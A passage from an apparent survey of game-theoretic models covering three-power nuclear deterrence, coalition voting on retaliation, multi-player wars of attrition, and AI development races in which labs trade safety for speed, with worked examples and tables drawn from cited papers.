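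This result takes the arsenals as given, but a small side that loses its deterrent has a strong incentive to build more warheads. The result also depends on one side having a small arsenal, which China would no longer have with 1,500 warheads. A shield big enough to stop China's missiles would then also stop most of Russia's. NDU Press' *Strategic Assessment 2025* warns that the planned American missile shield, Golden Dome, could threaten both countries' ability to retaliate and set off a costly arms race if the three don't agree on limits.

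### How many weapons are enough against two rivals?

American strategists have a similar dispute about warhead numbers. In *Requirements for Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control in a Two-Nuclear-Peer Environment* (Weaver and Woolf 2024), Weaver concludes that deterring China and Russia at the same time may take more than 1,550 deployed warheads. Glaser, Acton and Fetter (2023) defend the position in their title, *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia*. According to analysis from President Obama's second term, cited in an Atlantic Council article, the United States could meet its core targeting goals with about a third fewer weapons than New START allowed. That leaves some room for a larger Chinese force.

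Much of the disagreement is about targets. If the United States plans to destroy its rivals' weapons, every new Chinese silo adds to the number of warheads it needs. The Atlantic Council says this kind of planning leads to large warhead requirements and probably a three-party arms race. If the United States only threatens to destroy what its rivals value, a new silo doesn't raise the number it needs, provided that enough of its own warheads would survive an attack. In *Optimal Deterrence*, Acton (2025) argues that rivals' forces are too hard to destroy for targeting them to bring much benefit, and recommends a strategy that keeps the benefits of deterrence while reducing the risk of arms racing.

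Three powers can also start an arms race by accident. In a "trilemma", as Acton explains in earlier work, weapons that one state buys to counter a second can alarm a third, which may respond in turn. The Atlantic Council's *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (2022) found limited historical evidence for such chains. It found some signs of action and reaction among the three powers, but other factors had driven most of their decisions. China's arsenal was much smaller than the others during the period reviewed, so this is weak evidence about three equally armed powers.

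### Several defenders who must agree

So far a defender has been a single decision-maker. If several states share a threat, an attacker has to judge whether they will agree to carry it out. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) studies a hypothetical coalition whose members jointly own a weapon and vote on using it. In NATO, by contrast, the United States keeps control of its nuclear weapons in Europe, although the alliance's members also have to approve a nuclear mission.

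The coalition announces its voting rule in advance. Each member votes to retaliate with probability *p* after a real attack and with probability *q* after a false alarm, such as an accident that looks like an attack. If *n* equal members vote independently and the rule requires *τ* votes, the chance of retaliating after a real attack is

*R* = sum, for *k* from *τ* to *n*, of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

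where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members from *n*. Replacing *p* with *q* gives *F*, the chance of retaliating after a false alarm. An attacker that gains *B* if nobody retaliates and loses *C* if the coalition does will attack if *R* < *B*/(*B* + *C*). Doctors judge a medical test in the same way, by how often it detects a disease and how often it raises a false alarm, which is why Aambø calls this a classification problem.

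One of Aambø's settings has four members with *p* = 0.85 and *q* = 0.05:

| Votes needed | Retaliates after an attack | Retaliates after a false alarm | Attacking pays if the gain is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 18.5% | 2,000 times the cost |
| 2 | 98.8% | 1.4% | 82 times the cost |
| 3 (majority) | 89% | 0.05% | 8 times the cost |
| 4 (each has a veto) | 52% | under 0.001% | 1.1 times the cost |

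A single state with the same probabilities would retaliate 85 percent of the time, so the coalition with vetoes makes a less credible threat than any of its members would alone. The threat becomes less credible as members are added. Ten members with vetoes would retaliate after 20 percent of attacks, but if they needed only six votes, they would retaliate after 99 percent. These percentages also measure a defender's credibility. Seven members with vetoes would retaliate 32 percent of the time, which is within the range where Challenger 2's intentions decided the outcome in the earlier example.

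Vetoes also make it easier for an attacker to divide the coalition. If the attacker bribes or frightens one of the four members into voting no, a coalition with vetoes never retaliates. Under the majority rule, the other three must all vote yes, which happens 61 percent of the time. If two votes are enough, the coalition still retaliates 94 percent of the time.

Aambø picks the best threshold by subtracting *F* from *R* and finds that two votes out of four usually give the highest score. He calls this the majority rule, although he defines a majority as more than half, which would be three votes. The difference matters because his score treats a missed retaliation and a wrongful one as equally bad and ignores how often real attacks and false alarms occur. If a coalition faces 100 false alarms over several decades, its chance of retaliating wrongly at least once is 76 percent when it requires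 two votes, 5 percent when it requires three, and 0.06 percent when every member has a veto. If the weapons are nuclear, a coalition that seldom expects a real attack has good reason to require three votes or even give every member a veto.

In the less favourable settings, no voting rule does well. With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.2, a coalition that requires three of four votes retaliates after 48 percent of attacks and 3 percent of false alarms. Requiring only two votes raises these figures to 82 and 18 percent. Secret violations of an AI agreement are harder to spot than a missile attack, so a coalition trying to detect them would probably get results closer to these.

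Aambø also compares seven ways of weighting the votes across 14 settings, using a score on which 1 means perfect separation of attacks from false alarms and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Equal votes average 0.93. Letting one member decide, which he likens to the American role in NATO, averages 0.72. Giving the best-informed member more weight can beat equal votes, but it backfires if the coalition misjudges who is best informed.

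He acknowledges that his results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that members vote independently, but allies share intelligence and talk to one another. If all four relied on the same report and always voted alike, the chance of retaliation would be the same under every rule, 85 percent after an attack and 5 percent after a false alarm. Vetoes would then reduce credibility less than the table suggests, and voting would offer less protection against mistakes. The second assumption is that members vote honestly. If retaliation is expensive or dangerous, a member may vote no even when it is certain of an attack, and under a veto rule its vote alone would stop the others.

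Members that can retaliate on their own avoid this problem, but together they act like a coalition that needs only one vote to retaliate. If ten states could each sabotage a developer they suspected of racing, and each independently had a 5 percent chance of wrongly suspecting an innocent developer, the chance that at least one would attack it is about 40 percent.

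## Who gives way and when: wars of attrition with many players

The threshold game predicts how many developers will race, but it doesn't model time, and a standoff over who stops racing can last for months or years. In a *war of attrition*, which does model time, players' losses grow for as long as they stay in, and the last to leave wins. The biologist John Maynard Smith proposed it in 1974 to describe animals that compete by waiting instead of fighting. Economists have since applied it to strikes, oil drilling and firms in shrinking markets.

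### Two players and one prize

Suppose that developers A and B each pay *c* a month while both keep racing, and that when one stops, the other gets a prize *V*. If A stays for another short time *dt*, it pays *c* × *dt*. If B stops at a rate of λ a month, A's expected gain from staying is λ × *V* × *dt*. A is willing to randomise between leaving now and leaving later only if the two amounts are equal, so

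λ = *c*/*V*

With a prize of 10 and a cost of 1 a month, each developer has just under a 10 percent chance of stopping in any month, however long it has already held out. Since either may stop, the standoff lasts five months on average. Each developer therefore pays an average of 5 for an even chance of winning 10, so it expects to gain nothing, and their combined waiting costs equal the prize on average.

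Levin's *Wars of Attrition* (2004) describes another equilibrium, in which one player leaves at once because the other never intends to, so nothing is wasted. Levin also notes that in the equilibrium where both fight, the player who values the prize less is, oddly, more likely to win. If the prize is worth 5 to A and 10 to B, B has to leave at twice A's rate to keep A willing to stay, so A wins two times in three.

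With more than two players, the most efficient player can also be the most likely to give way. Wang (2022), in *N-Player War of Attrition with Complete Information*, gives the example of three firms in a market with room for two. The firms lose 3, 4 and 5 a period until one leaves, and the two that remain then earn 25, 24 or 23 a period, respectively. In the mixed equilibrium, the most efficient firm leaves 52 percent of the time and the least efficient only 14 percent.

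This oddity disappears if each player has a small chance of being a stubborn type that never quits. Levin shows that only one equilibrium then remains. As time passes and nobody leaves, each player becomes more convinced that the other is stubborn. Both must become certain at the same moment, because an ordinary player has no reason to wait once it is sure that its rival will never leave. The player who would take longer to convince its rival makes up the difference by sometimes leaving at the very start.

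Suppose the prize is worth 10 to both players, the cost is 1 a month, and A is 10 percent likely to be stubborn but B only 1 percent. At the exit rate found above, an ordinary A would certainly have left after 23 months and an ordinary B after 46. For these times to match, there must be a 90 percent chance that B gives up immediately. The chance is also 90 percent if each is 1 percent likely to be stubborn but the prize is worth only half as much to B as to A. A modest reputation for stubbornness can therefore win the contest at the start. If both players are 10 percent likely to be stubborn, neither gives up at the start, and there is a 1 percent chance that neither ever will.

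### More players than prizes

With *n* developers and room for *k* racers, the threshold game has *k* prizes, and *n* − *k* developers have to leave. Klemperer and Bulow's *The Generalized War of Attrition* (1999) analyses this kind of contest, with *N* + *K* firms competing for *N* prizes. Each firm knows how much it values a prize, but not how much the others do. The outcome depends on whether a firm can stop paying once it leaves.

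If firms competing for *N* prizes stop paying costs when they leave, all but *N* + 1 leave at once. Klemperer (2000), in *Why Every Economist Should Learn Some Auction Theory*, gives a short argument for the case of one prize. Suppose the prize is worth 100, staying costs 1 a day, and a player intends to leave tomorrow. If it has one rival, with a 1 percent chance of leaving today, the expected gain from waiting the extra day is 1, which equals the cost. If it has four such rivals, it wins by tomorrow only if all four leave today, and the chance of that is one in 100 million. It should therefore leave today. The same reasoning applied on every earlier day, so it should have left at the start. Waiting can be worthwhile only when one rival remains, so with five players, three leave immediately and two stay.

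Strictly speaking, the three players who value the prize least cannot quit immediately, because they cannot instantly find out who they are. Klemperer calls the conclusion that they do "correct in spirit". If players can quit only at fixed moments, for example, these three leave sooner as the gaps between those moments shrink.

Now suppose that leaving does not stop a firm's costs. Klemperer and Bulow's example is a fight over technical standards, in which every firm, even one that has given up on its own standard, loses money until the industry settles on one. In that case a firm's exit time does not depend on *K* or on what the others do. With one prize, a firm that is not among the last two pays until the end no matter when it gives up, and other firms determine when the end comes. Its exit time matters only if it is one of the last two, so it should choose the time that would be best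 against a single rival and keep to it.

The table applies Levin's formulas to five developers racing for one prize. The prize's value to each developer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30, and racing costs 1 a month.

| Average time | Those who leave stop paying | Those who leave pay half | Those who leave pay in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the first leaves | 0 | 4 days | 1 month |
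| Then until the second leaves | 0 | 19 days | 2.5 months |
| Then until the third leaves | 0 | 2.5 months | 5 months |
| Then until the fourth leaves | 10 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| **Whole contest** | **10 months** | **13 months** | **18.5 months** |
| **Total paid by all five** | **20** | **48** | **92.5** |

In the last column, the five developers together pay nearly four times what the winner gets, which is 25 on average. A developer with a prize of 15 leaves after 5.8 months in that column, whether it started with one rival or four.

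The middle column follows from the same condition that leaving slightly early must be neither better nor worse. A developer that leaves a day early saves a full day's cost. But the next round runs at half the speed, so the day it cut adds two days at half the daily cost, which cancels the saving.

The last round takes 10 months under every rule because the two developers who value the prize most are always the ones left. If only two developers had entered, the contest would have lasted five months. Adding rivals lengthens it even when the extra ones leave at once, because the two of five who value the prize most usually value it more than two developers picked at random. With ten developers, the contest lasts 12 months on average if a developer's costs stop when it leaves and 33 months if they continue.

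### Fixed plans, consolation prizes and other equilibria

Before this work, many people assumed that a contest among many players would look like the two-player one with longer formulas. The biologically minded Haigh and Cannings (1989), in *The n-person war of attrition*, had already found otherwise. In one of their models, *n* players compete for a single prize, and each chooses in advance how long to wait and cannot change its mind. The chance that a player has left by time *x* is

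(1 − e^(−*x*/*V*))^(1/(*n* − 1))

when waiting costs 1 per unit of time. With a prize of 10 and costs counted by the month, a player facing one rival is as likely as not to be gone after seven months. A player facing four rivals reaches that point in less than three weeks. Early exits are therefore common even when players cannot react to one another.

In their other main model, the players choose again after each exit, and each place in the order of leaving can carry its own prize. Helgesson and Wennberg (2012), in *The N-Player War of Attrition in the Limit of Infinitely Many Players*, restate the solution. If *V*ₖ is the prize for being the *k*th to leave, the average waiting time that each player chooses in round *k* is

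(*n* − *k*) × (*V*ₖ₊₁ − *V*ₖ)

When only the last player gets anything, the difference between successive prizes is zero in every round except the final one, so all but two players leave at once. Consolation prizes delay these exits. If the five places are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, the first three exits take a little over two months on average. A developer that outlasts some of its rivals may well keep more customers than one that stops first, so a forecaster should not expect the surplus developers to leave at once.

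When everyone's value is public knowledge, there are many other equilibria. Levin describes five players competing for two prizes, where any three may leave immediately because the other two are set to wait a long time. Players can also agree in advance on who wins after each possible first exit, so that one player leaves after a fight and two more follow at once. Levin rules out equilibria in which a player is certain to leave partway through, since that player would pay for nothing. Such exits make sense under the rule that everyone pays until the end, because leaving saves nothing.

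### When one exit is enough

When a standoff ends as soon as anyone gives way, as in the volunteer's dilemma, Wang's formula implies that identical players wait longer in larger groups. Each player needs the others to leave at a combined rate of *c*/*V*, the cost of waiting divided by the prize, to make waiting worthwhile, so each leaves at a lower rate when the group is larger. With a prize of 10 and a cost of 1 a month, the average wait is five months for two players, eight for five and nine for ten.

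Stubborn types can have the opposite effect. Kambe (2019), in *An N-person war of attrition with the possibility of a noncompromising type*, studies a group that needs one volunteer, where each member may be unable to serve and cannot prove it. This model again has a single equilibrium, and adding a member raises the chance that somebody volunteers immediately. Members who are impatient, lose little by doing the job or gain a lot from it tend to volunteer sooner. Others may not consider volunteering until later, which cannot happen with two players. *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (2023) describes a similar pattern among players with private values, in which at most one leaves instantly.

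### What people do

With two players, the theory predicts behavior in the laboratory fairly well. Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010), in *War of Attrition*, had nearly 200 people play 3,800 contests in pairs. Each person knew their own cost of staying in a shared market but not the other's, and whoever remained after the other left earned much more. Among experienced players, the one with the higher cost left first in 76 percent of contests and the one with the lower cost in 18 percent, while the rest ran out of time. When the costs differed widely, the higher-cost player nearly always left first. The median exit time matched the prediction. These results are good evidence that the player with less to gain from staying gives way, at least when people do not know each other's costs.

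Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008), in *Less fighting than expected*, also studied pairs with private costs and found that people gave up too soon, especially when they watched the cost rise on a clock. They had expected the opposite, because people spend too much in most experiments on contests where everyone pays their own bid. Fear of losses may explain some of the early quitting, since they calculated that players who dislike risk should leave a war of attrition earlier.

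In a three-player experiment by Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman, people stayed in too long. Everyone knew everyone's costs, and theory predicted that one particular player would volunteer immediately. Oprea and colleagues report that this player was the volunteer only 41 percent of the time, when a random guess would have been right a third of the time. The result is weak evidence about the effect of group size, because the players had different information from those in the other two studies, and because mistakes can only lengthen the wait when theory predicts an immediate exit. The prediction that surplus players leave at once is open to the same kind of error, but none of these three experiments tests it, since each contest ended with a single exit.

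### Who slows AI development first

Racing costs a developer money and exposes it to whatever danger the race creates. A developer that slows down saves the money but still bears the danger from those that continue. If the money matters more, the better fit is the rule under which a player's costs stop when it leaves. With ten developers and room for three, six would slow almost at once and the other four would compete for the three places. If the danger matters more, the better fit is the rule under which everyone bears costs until the end. Each developer would then hold out as long as it would against the smallest number of rivals, and the danger would last much longer for everybody.

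Most cases will fall in between. If a developer that slows in the five-developer example still bears 80 percent of the cost, the contest lasts 16 months on average. If it still bears only 20 percent, the first two developers slow within days and the contest lasts 11 months. The last round is the longest in both cases, so seeing three of the five developers slow down in the first weeks is weak evidence that the other two will soon follow.

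In the model, the cost is fixed, but the danger should fall each time a developer slows. A developer that causes a fifth of the danger removes that fifth for itself as well as for others by leaving, so it has a reason to leave earlier than the 80 percent case suggests. The model also assumes that exits are visible and permanent. A developer that can slow down in public and resume in secret gives up less by leaving, and its rivals have less reason to believe it has left.

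Threats can shorten the wait by adding a cost that stops when a developer slows. Suppose a government fines each developer 1 a month for racing in the 80 percent case. This doubles the cost of racing, but a developer that slows still pays only 0.8, now 40 percent of the racing cost. The average contest falls from 16 months to about six. A fine that continued after developers slowed would not speed up the early exits in this way.

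## How much safety competitors give up as their number grows: contests and race models

In a war of attrition, a developer decides only when to leave. In a race, it also decides how fast to go, and it can often go faster by spending less on safety. Some models support the common expectation that each new competitor makes the others more reckless, and others contradict it, mostly because their assumptions differ about who is harmed when a developer cuts corners.

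### When losers pay too

Suppose *n* identical developers compete for a prize worth *V*. Each gives up an amount of safety *x*, measured in the same units as the prize. The developer that gives up the most wins, but the losers also lose the safety they gave up. Economists call this an all-pay contest.

Rivals could narrowly beat a developer whose choice they could predict, so in equilibrium the developers randomise. Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that a given developer gives up *x* or less. A developer that gives up *x* beats all its rivals with probability *F*(*x*)^(*n* − 1), so it expects *V* × *F*(*x*)^(*n* − 1) − *x*. It will randomise only if every amount it might choose is worth the same to it. Giving up nothing is worth 0, so the other amounts must be worth 0 too, and

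*F*(*x*) = (*x*/*V*)^(1/(*n* − 1))

Each developer then gives up *V*/*n* on average, so the total averages *V* however many there are. The chance that none gives up more than *x* is (*x*/*V*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)), so the largest amount any of them gives up averages *nV*/(2*n* − 1). With ten developers, each one barely competes half the time, giving up less than a five-hundredth of *V*.

In a lottery contest, by contrast, a developer's chance of winning equals its share of all the safety given up, so the one that gives up most can still lose. Each developer gives up *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², the point where the loss from giving up a little more equals the gain in expected prize. Together they give up *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

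| Developers | All-pay: total | All-pay: largest | Lottery: total | Lottery: each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00*V* | 0.67*V* | 0.50*V* | 0.25*V* |
| 3 | 1.00*V* | 0.60*V* | 0.67*V* | 0.22*V* |
| 5 | 1.00*V* | 0.56*V* | 0.80*V* | 0.16*V* |
| 10 | 1.00*V* | 0.53*V* | 0.90*V* | 0.09*V* |

If only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, adding competitors makes both the all-pay contest and the lottery contest a little safer, because the winner gives up less safety. If every competitor's safety cuts add to the danger, adding competitors doesn't change the risk in the all-pay contest but increases it in the lottery contest.

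The all-pay contest has other equilibria. In some, two developers compete as if they were alone while the other eight stay out, because an outsider that joined in would lose on average. The total number of developers can therefore overstate how many are competing.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), leads to a gloomier conclusion. It has *n* teams, each with a capability drawn uniformly from 0 to μ. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That team's project succeeds with probability equal to its own *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's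 success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability matters more than risk-taking in determining who wins.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also makes disaster more likely, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*, so it costs ε/*n*. The two effects balance at

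*s* = μ/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, teams take every precaution.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. If all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the second-best team. To overtake it, the second team would have to set its safety Δ below the leader's. This is worthwhile only if the leader's safety is above Δ/*e*, so the leader lowers its safety to Δ/*e*.

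Armstrong and colleagues compare two teams with five, at enmities of 0.5 and 1. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| μ | Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | **3.0%** | 10% |
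| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | **1.3%** | 22% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 19% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0% | 17% | 39% |

More teams and more enmity usually mean more danger. The exception, in bold, is a case where teams know only their own capability. Weak teams then skimp on safety, but the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two once μ is above about 3.8.

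The danger is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to that position at the time, because the developers knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. At μ = 5, public knowledge of capabilities is the most dangerous, because a leader that knows its rival is close will cut its safety even if both are highly capable.

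### Why the contest and the race model disagree

In the all-pay contest, a developer that gives up safety bears the loss whether or not it wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team bears the loss only if it wins. With ten teams instead of two, that happens a tenth of the time instead of half, but each cut in safety still adds as much to the team's chance of winning. Teams therefore have more reason to cut safety as their number grows. Similarly, in auctions where only the winner pays, bidders facing more rivals bid closer to what the prize is worth to them, whereas if everyone pays, most bid very little.

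Real developers face both kinds of loss. A company that releases a badly tested product may lose customers and staff even if it never builds the most powerful system, as in the all-pay contest. The chance that the final system escapes control is closer to the loss in the race model. A forecaster who expects competitors to hold back because few of them can win is relying on the first kind of loss, which may be small next to the prize.

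### Noisier races and careless losers

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the smallest lead guarantees victory, and only the winner's system is dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax both assumptions for two competitors. They find that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead makes more difference to who wins. Unless a race is very decisive, making capabilities public tends to be safer than keeping them private, which reverses the earlier result for many races. When capabilities are public, some rivals learn that they are close and cut corners, while others learn that they are far apart and compete less. In a noisy race, the second effect is stronger.

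They also find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety matters more to the outcome. One reason is that losers tend to be less capable and take more risks. Another is that each competitor relies on the other's precautions, as people do with any public good.

To see what these changes do as numbers grow, suppose the teams are equally capable, with an enmity of 1, and that giving up a tenth of its safety improves a team's odds against each rival by about 22 percent. In a more decisive race, it improves them by about 49 percent. Using the same balance of gain and cost as before, the chances of disaster are:

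| Teams | Only the winner's safety matters | Same, more decisive race | Everyone's safety matters equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 63% | 75% |
| 10 | 44% | 72% | 94% |

In the first column, the chance of disaster never exceeds 50 percent, however many teams there are, because a team gains little by taking too much risk in a noisy race. In the last column, it approaches 100 percent. The teams are identical, so the difference comes entirely from their reliance on one another's precautions.

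Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study when a lagging state will use a technology before learning to make it safe. If the rivalry is moderate or the laggard is not very capable, it uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A capable laggard in a bitter rivalry may use one while still behind.

### Labs that choose their speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a newer model for calculating how fast a given number of labs would go. Each of *N* labs chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going faster leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all of them stand to gain. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and labs that finish earlier are more likely to win it.

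Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab accepts it. With equal labs, the answer is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs could gain together. The first term grows with *N* because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. If one rule bound all the labs, nobody could gain a lead and the danger would count in full, so the hurdle would be only *r*. With Gan's numbers, three racing labs have a hurdle of 8.3 percent a month, and the common rule has one of 0.25 percent.

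| | Computing power spent on capabilities | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The middle rows are weaker as predictions than they look, because Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets κ so that three labs spend half their computing power on capabilities. The comparison between different numbers of labs is more informative, but it assumes that the total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds its own fixed danger, the hurdle is 7.5 percent with two labs, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. Beyond three labs, each one slows a little, although the total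 danger still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

Safety spending is fixed in this model. When Gan raises it from 5 to 25 percent of computing power at every lab, the labs race faster, putting 75 percent into capabilities. This offsets part of the benefit, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent.

Gan also considers labs that publish every finding immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would bring all of them closer to danger, so they would slow to the speed of the common rule. Real publication would slow them less, because labs can delay it or keep some work secret.

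*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and a catastrophe becomes more likely. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm suffers from a rival's catastrophe whether or not it takes part in the race, so it might as well try to win.

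In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they make catastrophe less likely when there are fewer firms than the critical number and more likely when there are more. Limiting every firm's computing power could therefore raise the risk of catastrophe in a market with few firms, since they would have spent some of the lost resources on safety.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to caution. Gan's model gives less support to this. If one of three labs cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. When one of *N* labs slows only slightly, the others follow only if the prize is more than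 *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab keeps without winning. This always holds with two labs. With ten, the prize must be more than 80 times as large, or the rivals speed up.

### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model around reasoning similar to Dziuda's. Two players can each deploy an AGI worth *V* at a cost of *I*. The AGI is safe with probability π, which here grows with time spent on safety research, and otherwise causes a loss of *D* to each player. If it is safe, the player that waited gets a share *S* of the value. The payoffs are

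Deploying first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
Waiting: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both, so it cancels out when a player compares them. A player prefers to deploy first if *V* is more than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), whatever the size of *D*. To gain anything by deploying, it needs *V* to be more than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, because a player there deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. For example, with *I* = 1, π = 0.5 and nothing for the loser:

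| Loss from catastrophe to each | A player deploys if *V* is more than | It gains by deploying if *V* is more than | The two gain jointly if *V* is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 12 | 22 |
| 100 | 2 | 102 | 202 |

A worse catastrophe widens the region because it raises the value needed to make deployment worthwhile but not the value at which players deploy. The region exists whenever *D* is more than *SI*/((1 − 2*S*)(1 − π)). The condition printed in Tan's proof is different and does not follow from his thresholds.

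A player that thinks its AGI is safer than its rival's has another reason to hurry, which Tan calls the saviour premium. If *D* is 100 and the player believes its AGI is ten percentage points more likely to be safe, deploying first is worth an extra 10. That is more than the cost of 1, so the player would deploy even if the AGI had no economic value.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the player does not. Tan makes this assumption openly, since he is modelling a race already under way, and contrasts it with a nuclear standoff, where holding fire keeps the peace. But a player may not be sure. Suppose that with probability *h* the rival would wait too, in which case nobody gains or loses anything. With *S* = 0, a player then deploys if *V* is more than

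(*I* + *h*(1 − π)*D*)/π

With a loss of 100, even a 10 percent chance that the rival would wait raises the threshold from 2 to 12. The size of the catastrophe affects the threshold again once restraint has some chance of preventing it.

Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious accident short of global ruin, would not slow the race, because it would only raise players' estimates of *D*. But such an accident could also lower their estimates of π. If π fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the threshold would double from 2 to 4, since a player is less eager for a prize it will probably not get. This effect is modest, but it counts against Tan's conclusion.

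### From two players to many

Tan says that the cancellation still holds with more players, because *D* appears in each one's payoff, but he does not derive this. The claim is correct if one deployment settles the race and the others would certainly deploy. By the formula with *h*, it also becomes a better approximation as the number of players grows. Suppose the loss is 100 and each rival is 90 percent likely to wait, independently of the others. A player facing one rival deploys if *V* is more than 92. With nine rivals, the chance that all of them wait is 39 percent, and the threshold falls to 41.

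The extension fails if each deployment adds a separate risk. A player that holds back then reduces the total danger even if others go ahead, so *D* no longer cancels. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) similarly finds that a race to the bottom is more likely when firms' technologies are more alike. It adds that firms may also delay too long, because each wants to learn from a rival's experiment first.

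Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. One is liability that falls only on the player that deploys. The liability has to be 2*D* to make that player wait until deployment benefits both players, because it must count its rival's loss as well as its own. With *n* players, it has to be *nD*. No company could pay for a global catastrophe, and after one there might be nobody to collect. Tan therefore wants developers to deposit collateral before deploying and to forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. His formula, however, charges the liability only after a failure. If deploying without a certificate always forfeits the collateral, 2(1 − π)*D* would be enough, which is 10 instead of 20 in the first row of the table.

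The other way is to share the prize. The region disappears if the loser's share is at least (1 − π)*D*/(*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*), or 45 percent in the first row. With *n* players, the 2 becomes *n*, so among ten players each of the nine losers would need 9.8 percent, leaving the winner with about 12 percent. Prize sharing works because winning is then worth little more than losing, so a developer that expects to win has little reason to agree to it.

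### Threats that slow a race and threats that hasten it

The effect of a threat depends on which action or outcome triggers it. In the all-pay contest, suppose every developer that competes at all faces a penalty of half the prize *V*. With two developers, each competes half the time, and neither competes a quarter of the time. With ten, each competes 7 percent of the time, and nobody competes 46 percent of the time. The probability of competing solves the same equation as the probability of volunteering in the volunteer's dilemma. The penalty lowers the expected total safety given up from *V* to 0.25*V* with two developers and 0.17*V* with ten.

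If the penalty falls on the losers instead, the developers give up more safety. When each loser forfeits half of *V*, for instance because the winner will use its lead against them, the gap between winning and losing is 1.5*V*, and the developers give up that much safety in total. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such a threat corresponds to higher enmity.

Punishing the winner has little effect in that model. At the maximum enmity, taking away part of a successful winner's prize does not change anyone's safety, because it reduces the reward for winning and the loss from ruining one's own success in the same proportion. Punishing the team that causes a disaster works much better. If that team loses an additional 1, as much as it would have gained from success, then with μ = 1 and no information the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 30 percent with five teams and from 90 to 40 percent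 with ten. It stays below 50 percent for any number of teams.

In Gan's model, a lab would stay at the speed of the common rule if it lost about 2.7 percent of its expected payoff for each month it finished early. If an adversary instead sabotages labs at random, with a 1 percent chance each month of ending a lab's project before it finishes, a lab can escape the threat by finishing sooner, so the threat works like a higher discount rate. The hurdle for three labs rises from 8.3 to 11.3 percent, and the labs speed up to the maximum, as they do when a fourth lab joins. Leaving aside the projects that the sabotage ends, the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 to 81 percent.

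Monitoring can have a similar effect. Tan expects reliable information about rivals to calm a race while everyone knows that nobody is close to deploying. But near the end, a laggard that sees its rival about to finish may deploy an unsafe system first.

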